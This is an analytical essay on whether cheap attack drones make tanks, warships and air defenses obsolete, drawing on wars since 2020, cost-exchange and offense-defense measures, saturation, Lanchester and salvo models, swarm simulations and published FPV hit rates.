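# Drones against expensive weapons: what recent wars show about swarms, jamming, autonomy and cost

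## The claim about cheap drones and how it can be tested

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. It is steered remotely by a person, by software, or by both. For decades armies used drones mainly to watch the enemy, and in the 2000s the United States used large ones to fire missiles at militants who could barely shoot back. Since 2020 armies have used drones against each other, now millions a year, and the cheapest attack drones cost a few hundred dollars. Many analysts conclude that tanks, warships, crewed aircraft and air defense missiles are no longer worth their price. The argument has reached defense budgets. *NATO beware, drones can't replace tanks, experts warn* (Defense News, 2025) framed the alliance's choice as $500 drones or $5 million tanks.

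### Types of drone and the wars since 2020

Most of the argument concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera, usually with goggles. Its explosion normally destroys the drone along with the target. A one-way attack drone is larger, flies hundreds of kilometers and explodes at its target. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. Older designs such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 fire missiles from medium altitude and fly home. An interceptor drone is a cheap drone that destroys other drones in flight.

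Defenders also use guns, missiles, nets and jamming, which overwhelms a drone's radio or satellite-navigation signal with noise. The interception rate is the share of launched drones that the defender shoots down or diverts. A kill zone forms where there are many drones and few defenses. It is a belt on both sides of the front in which drones can find and strike almost anything that moves.

The evidence comes from these wars:

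- Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: Azerbaijan used TB2s and Israeli Harop one-way attack drones against the Armenian army, and publicized the footage.
- Myanmar, from 2021: resistance groups converted farm drones into bombers, and the army answered with jamming.
- Ukraine, from 2022: both armies came to use FPV drones by the million, and by July 2026 Ukrainian strikes on refineries had pushed Russia into overhauling its air defenses, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026).
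- Sudan, from 2023: the army and its paramilitary rival both strike far behind the front, and the United Nations put the deaths from drones in the first three weeks of October 2026 at 306.
- Gaza and the Red Sea, from October 2023: Hamas bombed Israeli guard towers with commercial drones, and Yemen's Houthi movement attacked merchant ships with drones and missiles.
- Israel and Iran, June 2025: Iran sent drones at Israel, while Israeli jets bombed Iran with help from small drones that agents had hidden there.
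- Thailand and Cambodia, July 2025: Thai drones struck Cambodian command posts, depots and artillery.
- The Iran war, 2026: Iran launched one-way attack drones at neighbors that hosted American forces, and these cheap drones did most of the damage to Gulf infrastructure, according to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*.

### The claim and the case against it

Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the Russian General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov, director of the Center for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies (CAST), a Moscow think tank, make the case most carefully. *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (Baluyevsky and Pukhov, 2026) attributes the tank's troubles to changes in how armies find and hit targets, rather than to thin armor. A tank exists to bring a protected gun within sight of the enemy. Drones, satellites and networks now expose almost everything near the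 front, and precise weapons can hit it from far beyond sight, so armies no longer need to bring a gun that close. On this view, extra protection does not help much, because it yields a vehicle with a short reach at a price approaching a fighter jet's. The tank's other job was to break through enemy lines, but armies can no longer gather unseen to attempt it.

CAST has gone further elsewhere. According to Khomenko and Frolova's *Russia's Tank Era Is Over*, a CAST article in the newspaper Kommersant said the era of massed armor was over and also expressed doubt about attack helicopters and heavy artillery. In an essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, drones replace crewed aviation in every function except tactical airlift. In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said of America's stored tanks, "Give them away. Buy a drone instead," according to DroneXL's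 *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt replace tanks with AI drones* (2024).

Baluyevsky and Pukhov make a narrower claim than the headlines suggest. They say the tank's role is over, but they still want armor. They would build the army's armored forces around fighting vehicles of 30 to 40 tons, cheap enough to lose, and would give infantry heavily protected mine-clearing vehicles.

The best reply is RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, written in the summer of 2025 by Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British think tank. Bronk grants that drones had become the main source of Russian losses, but argues that Russian troops would find them much easier to handle if minefields weren't holding the troops up and artillery and missiles weren't forcing them to disperse. Even with this support, most Ukrainian drones failed to reach a target, and Ukraine was slowly losing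 ground despite leading the world in their use. Bronk also makes a price comparison that drone enthusiasts tend to leave out. A guided bomb costs $20,000 to $30,000 and destroys armored vehicles, depots and factories, provided that an air force can get its jets within range.

Others doubt that drones caused the stalemate in Ukraine. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, suggest that drones may look dominant because armies on the ground maneuver badly. They cite a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. European Security & Defence's *Countering the drone threat to heavy armour* (2026) calls heavy armor indispensable in every conflict since 2020.

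In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that cheap precision weapons in large numbers have changed war as deeply as earlier revolutions did, but have made no other class of weapon redundant. The serious participants in the debate agree that drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. They disagree about how much of that effect would remain without the mines and guns around the drones, and about whether better-equipped or better-trained armies would get stuck in the same way.

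### Three questions that people merge

People disagree about cheap drones partly because they treat three questions as one: whether cheap weapons beat expensive ones, whether attackers beat defenders, and whether autonomy or coordination changes either answer.

Even if drones are much cheaper than the weapons they destroy, that doesn't show whether they favor attack or defense. When a Ukrainian FPV drone dives on a Russian armored vehicle, the drone is the attacker. But the vehicle is there because Russia is trying to advance, and each vehicle destroyed makes the advance more expensive. Ukraine is attacking at the tactical level, in a single engagement, to defend its territory at the strategic level. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) similarly says that Kyiv sees drones as a way to offset Russia's superiority in artillery. Cheap long-range drones can also help either side. A Shahed that hits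 a Ukrainian power station helps the invader, while a Ukrainian drone that hits a Russian refinery helps the invaded country, however deep into Russia it flies.

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, argued in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that cheap drones would favor the tactical defender. He reasoned that attackers have to move, which makes them visible, while defenders can stay still, watch through passive sensors and launch hundreds of drones at an approaching brigade. His one exception was Nagorno-Karabakh, where an attacker with modern weapons met a defender with twentieth-century ones. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, sets aside the question of whether drones favor offense or defense and stresses that cheap drones make it harder to concentrate forces, which defenders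 sometimes need to do too.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three similar claims: that drones favor the offense, that they let weak states catch up with strong ones, and that they end close combat. They found support for none of them in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Air defenses and jamming could stop drones, drones needed costly support and skilled people, and ground troops could still hide. The study is a good reason not to infer a revolution from one campaign, but it covers drones of more than 600 kilograms, such as the TB2, so it does not settle what effect millions of small FPV drones have.

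Drones have different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a pilot flies the drone by radio until it hits. A fiber-optic drone also has a pilot, but the signal travels through a thin glass cable that unspools behind the drone, so radio jamming cannot block it. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so it can still hit if it loses the signal near the target. A fully autonomous drone finds, chooses and attacks a target with no human decision after launch. A Shahed on a preset route does not fit neatly into these levels. Nobody flies it, but it is not fully autonomous because a person picked the coordinates. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as moving toward greater autonomy in increments.

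Coordination is a separate property. Drones in a salvo are sent at the same time but don't coordinate among themselves, while drones in a swarm share information and divide the task during the attack. Samuel Bendett, an analyst who advises the research organization CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the members of a working swarm must securely exchange data about their own condition, their flight and any change at the target. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said such a group might send a few drones ahead to make air defenses fire, then push the rest through the gap. Operation Spider Web, in which Ukraine hit Russian air bases with more than 100 FPV drones in June 2025, relied heavily on human direction, so it was closer to a salvo. Writers, including Baluyevsky and Pukhov, use "swarm" loosely for any large number of drones, so claims about swarms in combat need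 checking against the definition. In February 2024, CNAS (2024) found that people still piloted most drones in Ukraine and that few drones shared a network.

### Measuring cost, balance and obsolescence

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on an attack or a defense, divided by what the other side loses or spends because of it. Schmidt's favorite comparison, a $5,000 drone against a $5 million tank, gives a ratio of 1 to 1,000, but only if every drone destroys a tank. A sounder starting point is cost per hit, the full price of one attempt divided by the probability that it hits. Suppose one drone in fifty hits and each hit destroys a tank. The cost per hit is then $250,000 and the ratio falls to 1 to 20, not counting the crew or the scout drone that found the target. That would still favor the attacker, but if only one drone in a thousand hit, the attacker would spend as much on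 drones as the tank is worth.

For air defense, the cost ratio should be considered alongside the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Zagorodnyuk notes that when nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, stopping them cost far more than the drones themselves. That is a real problem if hundreds come every night, but an expensive missile that saves a power station may be worth its price.

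The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is relative to defending, measured by the resources each side needs to offset the other. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1, and a weapon that raises it to 5 to 1 favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that such a ratio applies only to a given objective, form of conflict and pair of opponents, and that it can shift as both sides spend more, a change that formal models can describe. The balance can also shift as the two sides adapt to each other. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, conclude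 that drones could help Taiwan defend itself if it buys them cheaply, keeps producing them and can deal with China's countermeasures.

A weapon is obsolete when, even after adapting, it can no longer do its job at an acceptable cost. Being vulnerable is not enough to make it obsolete. Charles Oliviero and Phil Halton, two retired Canadian officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recall that pundits thought the machine gun meant the end of infantry. Infantry survived by learning to fight together with tanks, artillery and aircraft. Horse cavalry faced the same guns and did not recover, and Baluyevsky and Pukhov compare the tank's defenders to the Soviet marshal who insisted that the horse would yet prove its worth.

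The claim that drones have made tanks obsolete would be stronger if an army with tanks to spare stopped attacking with them and took ground just as well. It would also be stronger if jammers, cages and active protection (systems that shoot down incoming munitions) cost more than the vehicles they save. It would be weaker if losses per attack fell once crews adapted, or if commanders with plenty of drones kept risking tanks because nothing else did the job. Heavy losses alone are weak evidence, since armies have always accepted them for objectives they wanted badly enough. Continued use is ambiguous too, since Baluyevsky and Pukhov attribute it to technological backwardness and a shortage of drones on both sides. An army that has stopped sending tanks forward may also be running out of them.

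### The evidence and its biases

No public record lists every drone launch and its result. The most abundant evidence is video, which drone units film routinely and publish when it makes them look good. They have little reason to post footage of a drone that loses its signal over a field. Published videos can therefore prove that a cheap drone can destroy a tank, but they reveal almost nothing about how often this happens.

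Ministries and armies count their own kills and have an obvious motive to exaggerate the totals, but the two sides in Ukraine attribute similar shares to drones. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones caused more than 70 percent of battlefield losses on both sides in 2025, and Baluyevsky and Pukhov cite Russian statistics with the same figure for casualties as of early 2025. Zagorodnyuk puts the drone units' share of enemy casualties above 80 percent. The rough size of the share is somewhat more credible because enemies agree on it. But it doesn't measure how often drone attacks succeed, since it also rises when artillery runs short of shells and includes vehicles that a mine had already stopped.

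Production figures are less reliable. The Hoover essay puts Ukraine's production at 10 million drones a year and its use at 9,000 a day, or about 3.3 million a year. Zagorodnyuk reports 4 million made and deployed in 2025. Stockpiles, rejects and different definitions of a drone might explain the gap, but neither production figure is reliable enough for precise calculations.

Independent researchers also count wrecks in photographs and satellite images. These counts give a minimum figure for losses that a ministry cannot inflate, but they miss wrecks that were never photographed, and a picture of a burned vehicle rarely shows whether a mine, a shell or a drone hit it first.

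Interviews explain how things work better than counts do, but they cover only people who agreed to talk. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 anonymous Ukrainians and Australians, including frontline soldiers, drone developers and defense officials. They know the subject well, but many have reason to think well of drones, and no Russians took part. In an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainian operators reportedly "destroyed" nearly twenty armored vehicles in a day. Oliviero and Halton note that the armies published no results, so the only account is from a newspaper. The troops facing the drones had also never encountered so many before.

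Commentators also have interests. Schmidt, who in Noema's *AI & Drones* calls this the largest revolution in military affairs in history, has founded military drone companies. Armin Papperger, who dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026, runs Rheinmetall, which makes tanks. Oliviero commanded a tank regiment. Russian analysts work under laws against criticizing the war. According to CAST's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?*, they get some leeway if they blame "military science" and don't implicate the Kremlin.

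## What mathematical models predict when drones multiply

### Saturation

An air defense can engage only so many targets in one attack. Its radars and crews handle a limited number at a time, and its launchers eventually run empty. The simplest model of a mass attack has the attacker launch N drones at a defense that can engage at most K of them and stops each one it engages with probability q. On average, the number that get through is

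N − q × min(N, K)

where min(N, K) means whichever of the two is smaller. Take a defense with K = 100 and q = 0.9. If 50 drones come, it engages them all and stops 45, so 5 arrive. If 200 come, it engages 100 and stops 90, so 110 arrive. The attacker launched four times as many drones and got 22 times as many through. Below the limit, one more arrival takes ten more drones. Above it, every extra drone arrives.

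The defender can also buy more capacity. Doubling K to 200 cuts arrivals from 110 to 20, while perfect accuracy with K still at 100 cuts them only to 100. A saturated defense therefore gains far more from additional guns, jammers and cheap interceptors than from better accuracy. It needs about 1.1 more units of capacity to offset each additional drone, so the outcome depends on what a unit costs compared with a drone and on whether the unit can be reused, as a gun can but a missile can't.

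Even if the defender keeps pace with the attacker, more drones get through as the attack grows. If N and K both grow tenfold, the share that gets through stays at 10 percent, but the number rises from 5 out of 50 drones to 50 out of 500. To keep that number down, the defender has to raise q, for instance by shooting twice at each drone. If the two shots fail independently, only 1 drone in 100 survives both, so an average of 0.5 drones get through in an attack by 50. If both shots fail for the same reason, such as a jammed radar, the second shot doesn't help.

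Averages also make a defense look better than it is when it must stop every drone. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of 50 drones, and the results are independent, its chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 200.

### Lanchester's square law and Hughes's salvo equations

The saturation formula leaves out the defender's own losses. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester, writing during the First World War, modeled a battle in which both sides shrink. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, a the rate at which one A unit destroys B units, and b the rate at which one B unit destroys A units. Then, with t for time,

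dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under Lanchester's square law, each side loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's effectiveness. If the two sides have A and B units with effectiveness a and b, then aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. If 200 units fight 100 equally effective ones to the finish, the larger side wins with about 173 left. The smaller side would need weapons four times as effective to draw.

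Lanchester's square law favors many cheap weapons over a few good ones, because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to the quality of its weapons. The law assumes that every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon and keeps firing until destroyed. If the fire is unaimed, as when shells fall on an area, a more crowded force also loses more, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers. An attack drone fits neither version well, because it attacks only once and the target may shoot it down on the way.

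Navies met the same difficulty when guided missiles replaced guns. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, gives the Exocet missiles used against British ships in 1982 as an example of the change. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School replaced the continuous stream of shells with separate volleys. In the notation of *Salvo Combat Model* (2020), an explainer of Hughes's work, one exchange between a Red and a Blue fleet costs them

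ΔA = −(βB − yA) / w and ΔB = −(αA − zB) / x

The symbols mean the following:

- A and B are the numbers of Red and Blue ships, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes in those numbers after one exchange.
- α and β are the well-aimed missiles that each Red and each Blue ship fires per salvo.
- y and z are the incoming missiles that each Red and each Blue ship can stop per salvo.
- w and x are staying power, the number of hits that put one Red or one Blue ship out of action. One hit therefore does damage u = 1/w to a Red ship and v = 1/x to a Blue one.

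A fleet cannot lose fewer than zero ships or more than it has. Apart from staying power, this is the same as the saturation formula with perfect interception of up to zB missiles.

Suppose a fleet has four ships, each of which can stop five missiles and survive one hit but not two. Twenty missiles do no damage, 24 put two ships out of action, and 28, just 40 percent more than the first salvo, put all four out of action. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, warns of this kind of instability, which arises when firepower outgrows the ability to survive it. Hughes also proposes the fractional exchange ratio, which is the share of the enemy's force destroyed divided by the share of one's own force lost, and uses it to compare fleets of equal cost. A fair test of cheap drones would likewise set a billion dollars' worth of them against a billion dollars' worth of ships.

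### How Davis applies the equations to land war

Davis, a US Army special operations officer, treats drones as salvos and concludes that both models hold on today's battlefield, but at different moments. Hughes found that a weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if it spreads out and strikes effectively first, although he had set out to argue for fewer, more capable ships. Davis applies this to troops within reach of enemy drones, who should disperse because a large formation attracts more sensors and strikes. But taking or holding a position still requires numbers, as Lanchester said. An attacking force therefore has to suppress the enemy's drones and sensors, concentrate quickly, and scatter again before they recover.

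Davis expects the problem to grow because of Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the total demand for coal. Cheaper sensors and processors likewise lead armies to use more of them. Davis calculates that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American guided antitank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the army gets 13 times the effect for the same money. A single operator flying one drone after another could attack an approaching tank six times before coming within range of its gun.

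The argument about concentration is stronger than the price comparison. The price comparison compares drone hits with missiles fired and assumes that a drone hit is equal to a missile hit. It also assumes that the price and success rate stay the same however many drones the army buys. Moreover, six drones that arrive one at a time are not a salvo in Hughes's sense. If the tank can stop one drone per attack, six drones arriving singly score no hits, while six arriving together score five. Timing makes no difference against a tank with no defenses, so simultaneous arrival is worth paying for only to the extent that targets can protect themselves.

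### Growing investment and the offense-defense balance

Lanchester and Hughes start with two forces of a given size, while Garfinkel and Dafoe consider what happens as both sides keep adding to their forces. They model a conflict with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender's investment of D. Success might mean territory taken or missiles that hit. They derive two measures of the offense-defense balance from this function. The first extends Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio to any result the attacker might want, and the second is the result the attacker can expect at a fixed ratio. Growth favors offense if attackers do better on these measures as D rises, and defense if they do worse.

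For ground invasions, growth in investment favors offense at low levels and defense at high ones. The model behind this result assumes a front with n points where an attack might come. At most m units can fight effectively at any one point, and an attacker loses b units for each defending unit it overcomes there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D units evenly, with D/n at each point. The attacker chooses its points and sends m units to each of as many as it can fill. At each of these, m − b × D/n units break through, or none if that number is negative. The attacker's success is the total number of units that break through.

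Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points, a limit of one unit per point, and a two-to-one advantage for the defender. With equal forces on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Breakthrough at each attacked point | Total breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
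| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the attacker gains by concentrating where the defender is weak. As the armies grow, the defender can hold every point. Once the defender has five units, no attacker can break through, however large, because only one unit of attackers fits at each point and half a unit of defenders is enough to stop it.

Drones could change where a real front falls in this table. The model assumes that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, but a defender's drones can fly to the attacked point within minutes, so a small force can cover a long front. That would favor defense at lower levels of investment, as Hammes expected. The attacker's drones favor offense if they thin out the defenders at the chosen point before the assault.

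An attack on a single target such as a warship is a different case. For missiles, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it aims at, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. If A and D grow by the same factor, the exponent stays the same and the number of hits grows in proportion to A, much as in the saturation formula. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker, unless the defender can build a wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

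Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance. Drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so defenders might eventually fill the air around a target. They call a late turn toward defense "plausible but far from certain," and say that growth in swarms would probably help attackers first. They don't estimate how many drones it would take to reach the turn. The invasion model assumes that only a limited number of attackers fit at one point. Drones can approach from any direction and at any height, so the limit may be much looser in the air. The model also covers only one round, so it excludes an attacker who sends one wave to empty the launchers and a second to hit the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they have not explored this in depth.

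### Two simulations of swarm against swarm

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) have since simulated defensive swarms directly in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. In their simulations, 50 to 100 drones attacked a valuable target, and 30 to 400 defending drones took off from it to meet them. Each drone shot at the nearest enemy and was less likely to kill it at longer distances. The attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew toward the center of the attacking swarm. The researchers varied the weapons' range and rate of fire and averaged each result over five random starting positions.

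In every setting, the share of attackers that survived fell from nearly all to nearly none as the number of defenders passed a critical value. Clark and colleagues call this value the effective size of the attacking swarm. It is proportional to the number of attackers and to the 0.6 power of the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders'. It also includes a range factor of about 5e^(−1.8r), where r is the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers'. To win, the defenders must number about twice the effective size.

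Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between two types of defensive drone against 50 attackers. One type has two-thirds of the attackers' range and twice their rate of fire, while the other matches the attackers in both. The defender would need about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones, so the longer-ranged drone is the better buy unless it costs over about 20 percent more. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the number needed by only about a third, while that number rises one for one with the number of attackers.

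The formula for range no longer holds when the defenders' weapons reach less than about 0.6 times as far as the attackers'. If the defenders' range is very short, the effective size of the attacking swarm increases by a factor of 10 to 100. Clark and colleagues think this critical range is related to the distance at which attackers start to dodge, which they did not vary. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons and flight performance. The attackers went around the defenders, fought them in a chase, and destroyed them all along with the target. Defenders that are no faster than the attackers apparently need weapons that reach farther than the distance at which the attackers start to dodge. These results depend on the simulation's rules, and the researchers say that checking those rules against real drones is a separate task.

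In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), Ross Allen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, simulated 8 to 12 intruders attacking several fixed sites defended by 10 to 16 interceptors. The interceptors were faster, flying at 70 to 80 meters per second compared with 45 to 55 for the intruders. Each interceptor could destroy one intruder, and there were always at least as many interceptors as intruders.

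Allen compared three tactics. In the crudest, each interceptor chased the nearest intruder. The second spread the interceptors out so that every intruder had a pursuer, if possible. The third used game theory to plan the interceptors' routes, assuming that the intruders would choose their best response, and updated the plan as the fight went on. Allen tested the second and third tactics on the same 500 random scenarios.

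When the intruders made evasive turns, the crudest tactic stopped 80.2 percent of them but protected all the sites in only 14.6 percent of trials. If ten drones each independently had an 80.2 percent chance of being stopped, all ten would be stopped about 11 percent of the time, which is close to that result. Covering every intruder raised the share of trials in which all the sites were protected to 94.6 percent, and using game theory raised that to 96.8 percent. Against intruders that did not evade, the gain from game theory was smaller, from 95.8 to 96.6 percent, and there was weaker evidence that it was real.

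Most of the improvement thus came from not sending two interceptors after one drone while another flew past, and the game theory added about two points. The study shows how much capacity a defense can waste through poor coordination, but it does not test saturation, because the defenders always had enough interceptors. The conditions also favored the defenders. The interceptors knew every drone's position and could communicate without limit, the intruders' turns were scripted in advance, and nothing changed altitude.

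### The case that massed drones will not always get through

In 1932 the British statesman Stanley Baldwin said that "the bomber will always get through." *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests this claim for drones against the engineering of radar and air defense. An aircraft can defeat an air defense by avoiding detection or by saturating the defense. The paper finds that current drones gain little advantage over the best defenses by trying to avoid detection. A TB2 drone has a wider wingspan than an F-16 fighter, and size matters less than the aircraft's shape and the radar's frequency. Flying low works less well against radars on masts, hills or aircraft. Many radars ignore slow objects to screen out birds and clutter, but operators can change that filter, and modern computers can handle the extra targets. Stealth would help, but it would make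 the drones expensive.

Calcara and colleagues object that the saturation argument holds the defense (K in the formula) constant while the number of drones rises. Jammers and microwave weapons do not run out of ammunition. The Russian Pantsir system can fire 750 cannon rounds before it reloads, and airburst shells raise the chance that a shot hits something. Remote control lets defenders spread out their launchers, and they can use patrol drones too. Cheap drones also have to trade range against payload, so hardening the most important sites and giving them their own close defenses may be enough.

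These are good reasons to doubt that saturation is inevitable, but they don't show that the defense can afford to keep up. At its full rate of fire, the Pantsir uses its 750 rounds in 18 seconds, enough to shoot down 15 drones if each kill takes 50 rounds. Calcara and colleagues accept that mass "might very well yield an offensive advantage" and make no firm prediction. Like their study of earlier drone wars, this study leaves out FPV drones and Shaheds. The objection to treating the defense as fixed applies to these drones too, but the radar evidence mostly concerns larger aircraft.

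### Assumptions that field data can check

Most of the arithmetic above assumes that drones succeed or fail independently. Daily counts of launches and arrivals can test this. If 200 drones attack every night and each has a 10 percent chance of getting through, independent losses would let through about 20 on average, and between roughly 12 and 28 on 19 nights out of 20. If the nightly count swings between 5 and 60, the losses have common causes, such as weather, a new flight route or a radar out of action. The same counts can reveal saturation, because arrivals should rise much faster once an attack exceeds the defense's capacity. Measured interception rates exist for Ukraine, but most come from the defender.

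The models also count drones instead of dollars, or give each drone a fixed price, though the price may change as the defense does. If a jam-resistant drone costs three times as much as the old one and hits twice as often, its cost per hit is 50 percent higher, and an estimate based on the old price overstates how many drones the attacker can afford. Contracts and prices from different years can show whether drone prices are changing in this way.

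Finally, in all of these formulas, neither side learns between attacks. Davis reports that the two armies in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. A hit rate measured in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn, so rates used in a model need dates. This matters most for predictions about much larger attacks, because the defense that stopped 90 percent of 50 drones may have changed by the time the attacker has built 500.

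## How often small attack drones hit

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most detailed public record of an FPV hit rate. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served as a volunteer on a drone team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. He reports that 43 percent of the team's flights ended with the drone exploding on the intended target. He also recorded why many of the other flights failed, showing what can go wrong at each stage of an attack.

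### From finding a target to confirming the damage

An attack usually starts with a small reconnaissance quadcopter that watches the front for targets. According to Molloy, drones supply 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Soldiers have responded by moving in groups of two or three, which make less tempting targets, as Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues report in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. Bad weather also protects them. In January 2026 the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, hit 22 percent fewer Russian soldiers than in December. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, blamed fog, blizzards and a lull in Russian assaults, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones flew three sorties per minute in January*.

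Wind, rain, snow or fog can stop a crew from launching an FPV drone even when it has a target. Few FPV drones have night vision, and winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours. Jajcay found that about a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The crew could fix some with a software update and stripped many of the others for parts. Up to a dozen teams might compete for a handful of radio frequencies, so a crew could wait half an hour for a free one. When Ukrainian jammers were on, nobody could fly, sometimes for hours.

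The pilot may sit 10 kilometers or more from the target. The drones Jajcay describes had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relied on knowing the terrain and on a navigator who watched the video from other drones. Even experienced pilots flew into trees and power lines, and batteries died in flight. Jamming and interference from other drones could cut the radio link at any point.

A fiber-optic drone avoids those radio problems but depends on its cable, which can snag or tangle. The cable regularly snaps on long flights, according to DroneXL (2026). In March 2026 a Ukrainian platoon disclosed a version with a backup radio link, which adds about $60 to the price. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a crew commander complaining that few fiber-optic drones on the market were truly reliable. Quality varied sharply between batches.

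The last few seconds of flight are difficult for a radio-controlled drone even without jamming. As the drone descends, buildings, hills and trees block the signal, and the pilot may have to let it coast toward the target without control. This often isn't precise enough to hit a doorway or basement entrance. Soldiers may also shoot at the drone with shotguns, and nets or metal screens can catch it or set off its charge away from a vehicle's armor.

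Even if the drone reaches its target, the charge still has to explode and do enough damage. An FPV drone carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive, so a hit on thick frontal armor may do little damage, while one on the roof or rear can disable the vehicle. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports, based on data shared by Ukrainian special operators, that stopping a heavily modified Russian armored vehicle takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average.

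The attacking drone's video ends at impact, so a crew usually needs a second drone to see the damage. Ukrainian units log the result in DELTA, the army's digital battlefield system. They earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for more drones and other equipment.

### Why good odds at every stage give a low overall rate

A drone has to pass every stage, so its chance of success is a product:

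P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing one stage after passing all the earlier ones. With seven stages and an 85 percent chance at each, P is 32 percent. Raising the chance at one stage to 95 percent raises P to 36 percent. If an active jammer cuts the chance at one stage to 20 percent, P drops to about 8 percent, even with a good pilot and warhead.

Jajcay's figures account for about 90 of every 100 flights, assuming his categories don't overlap. The fourth row below shows the rest.

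| What happened | Flights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | 3 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | 3 |
| The drone missed, crashed, lost power or failed in some other way | 10 |
| The drone hit, but the charge did not explode | 10 |
| The drone hit and exploded | 43 |

About 63 percent of flights escaped jamming and interference, 84 percent of those reached the target, and 81 percent of the drones that reached it exploded. These losses compound, so about 43 percent of flights reached the target and exploded. The table leaves out drones that never took off. If a quarter of the drones are faulty and the crew cannot repair any of them, 100 delivered drones produce about 32 hits.

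The figure for enemy jamming is an average of very different situations. Jajcay says FPV flights became practically impossible when enemy jammers were on. Some losses were therefore avoidable, and he blames commanders who insisted on flying where jammers were almost certainly working.

### Published hit rates and why they differ

Besides Jajcay's tally, these are the main published estimates:

- Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Most of those that struck armored vehicles did not destroy them.
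- *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions*, published in May 2026, gives a typical effectiveness of 20 to 50 percent. The range comes from Ukrainian sources, and the author warns that the data are fragmentary.
- The Unmanned Systems Forces reported 197,710 strike flights and 76,859 verified targets in their first 100 days as an enlarged group, from June to September 2025, according to Anisimova's *Commander of the Ukrainian Armed Forces’ Unmanned Systems Presents 100-Day Report* (2025). That is about 39 targets per 100 flights.

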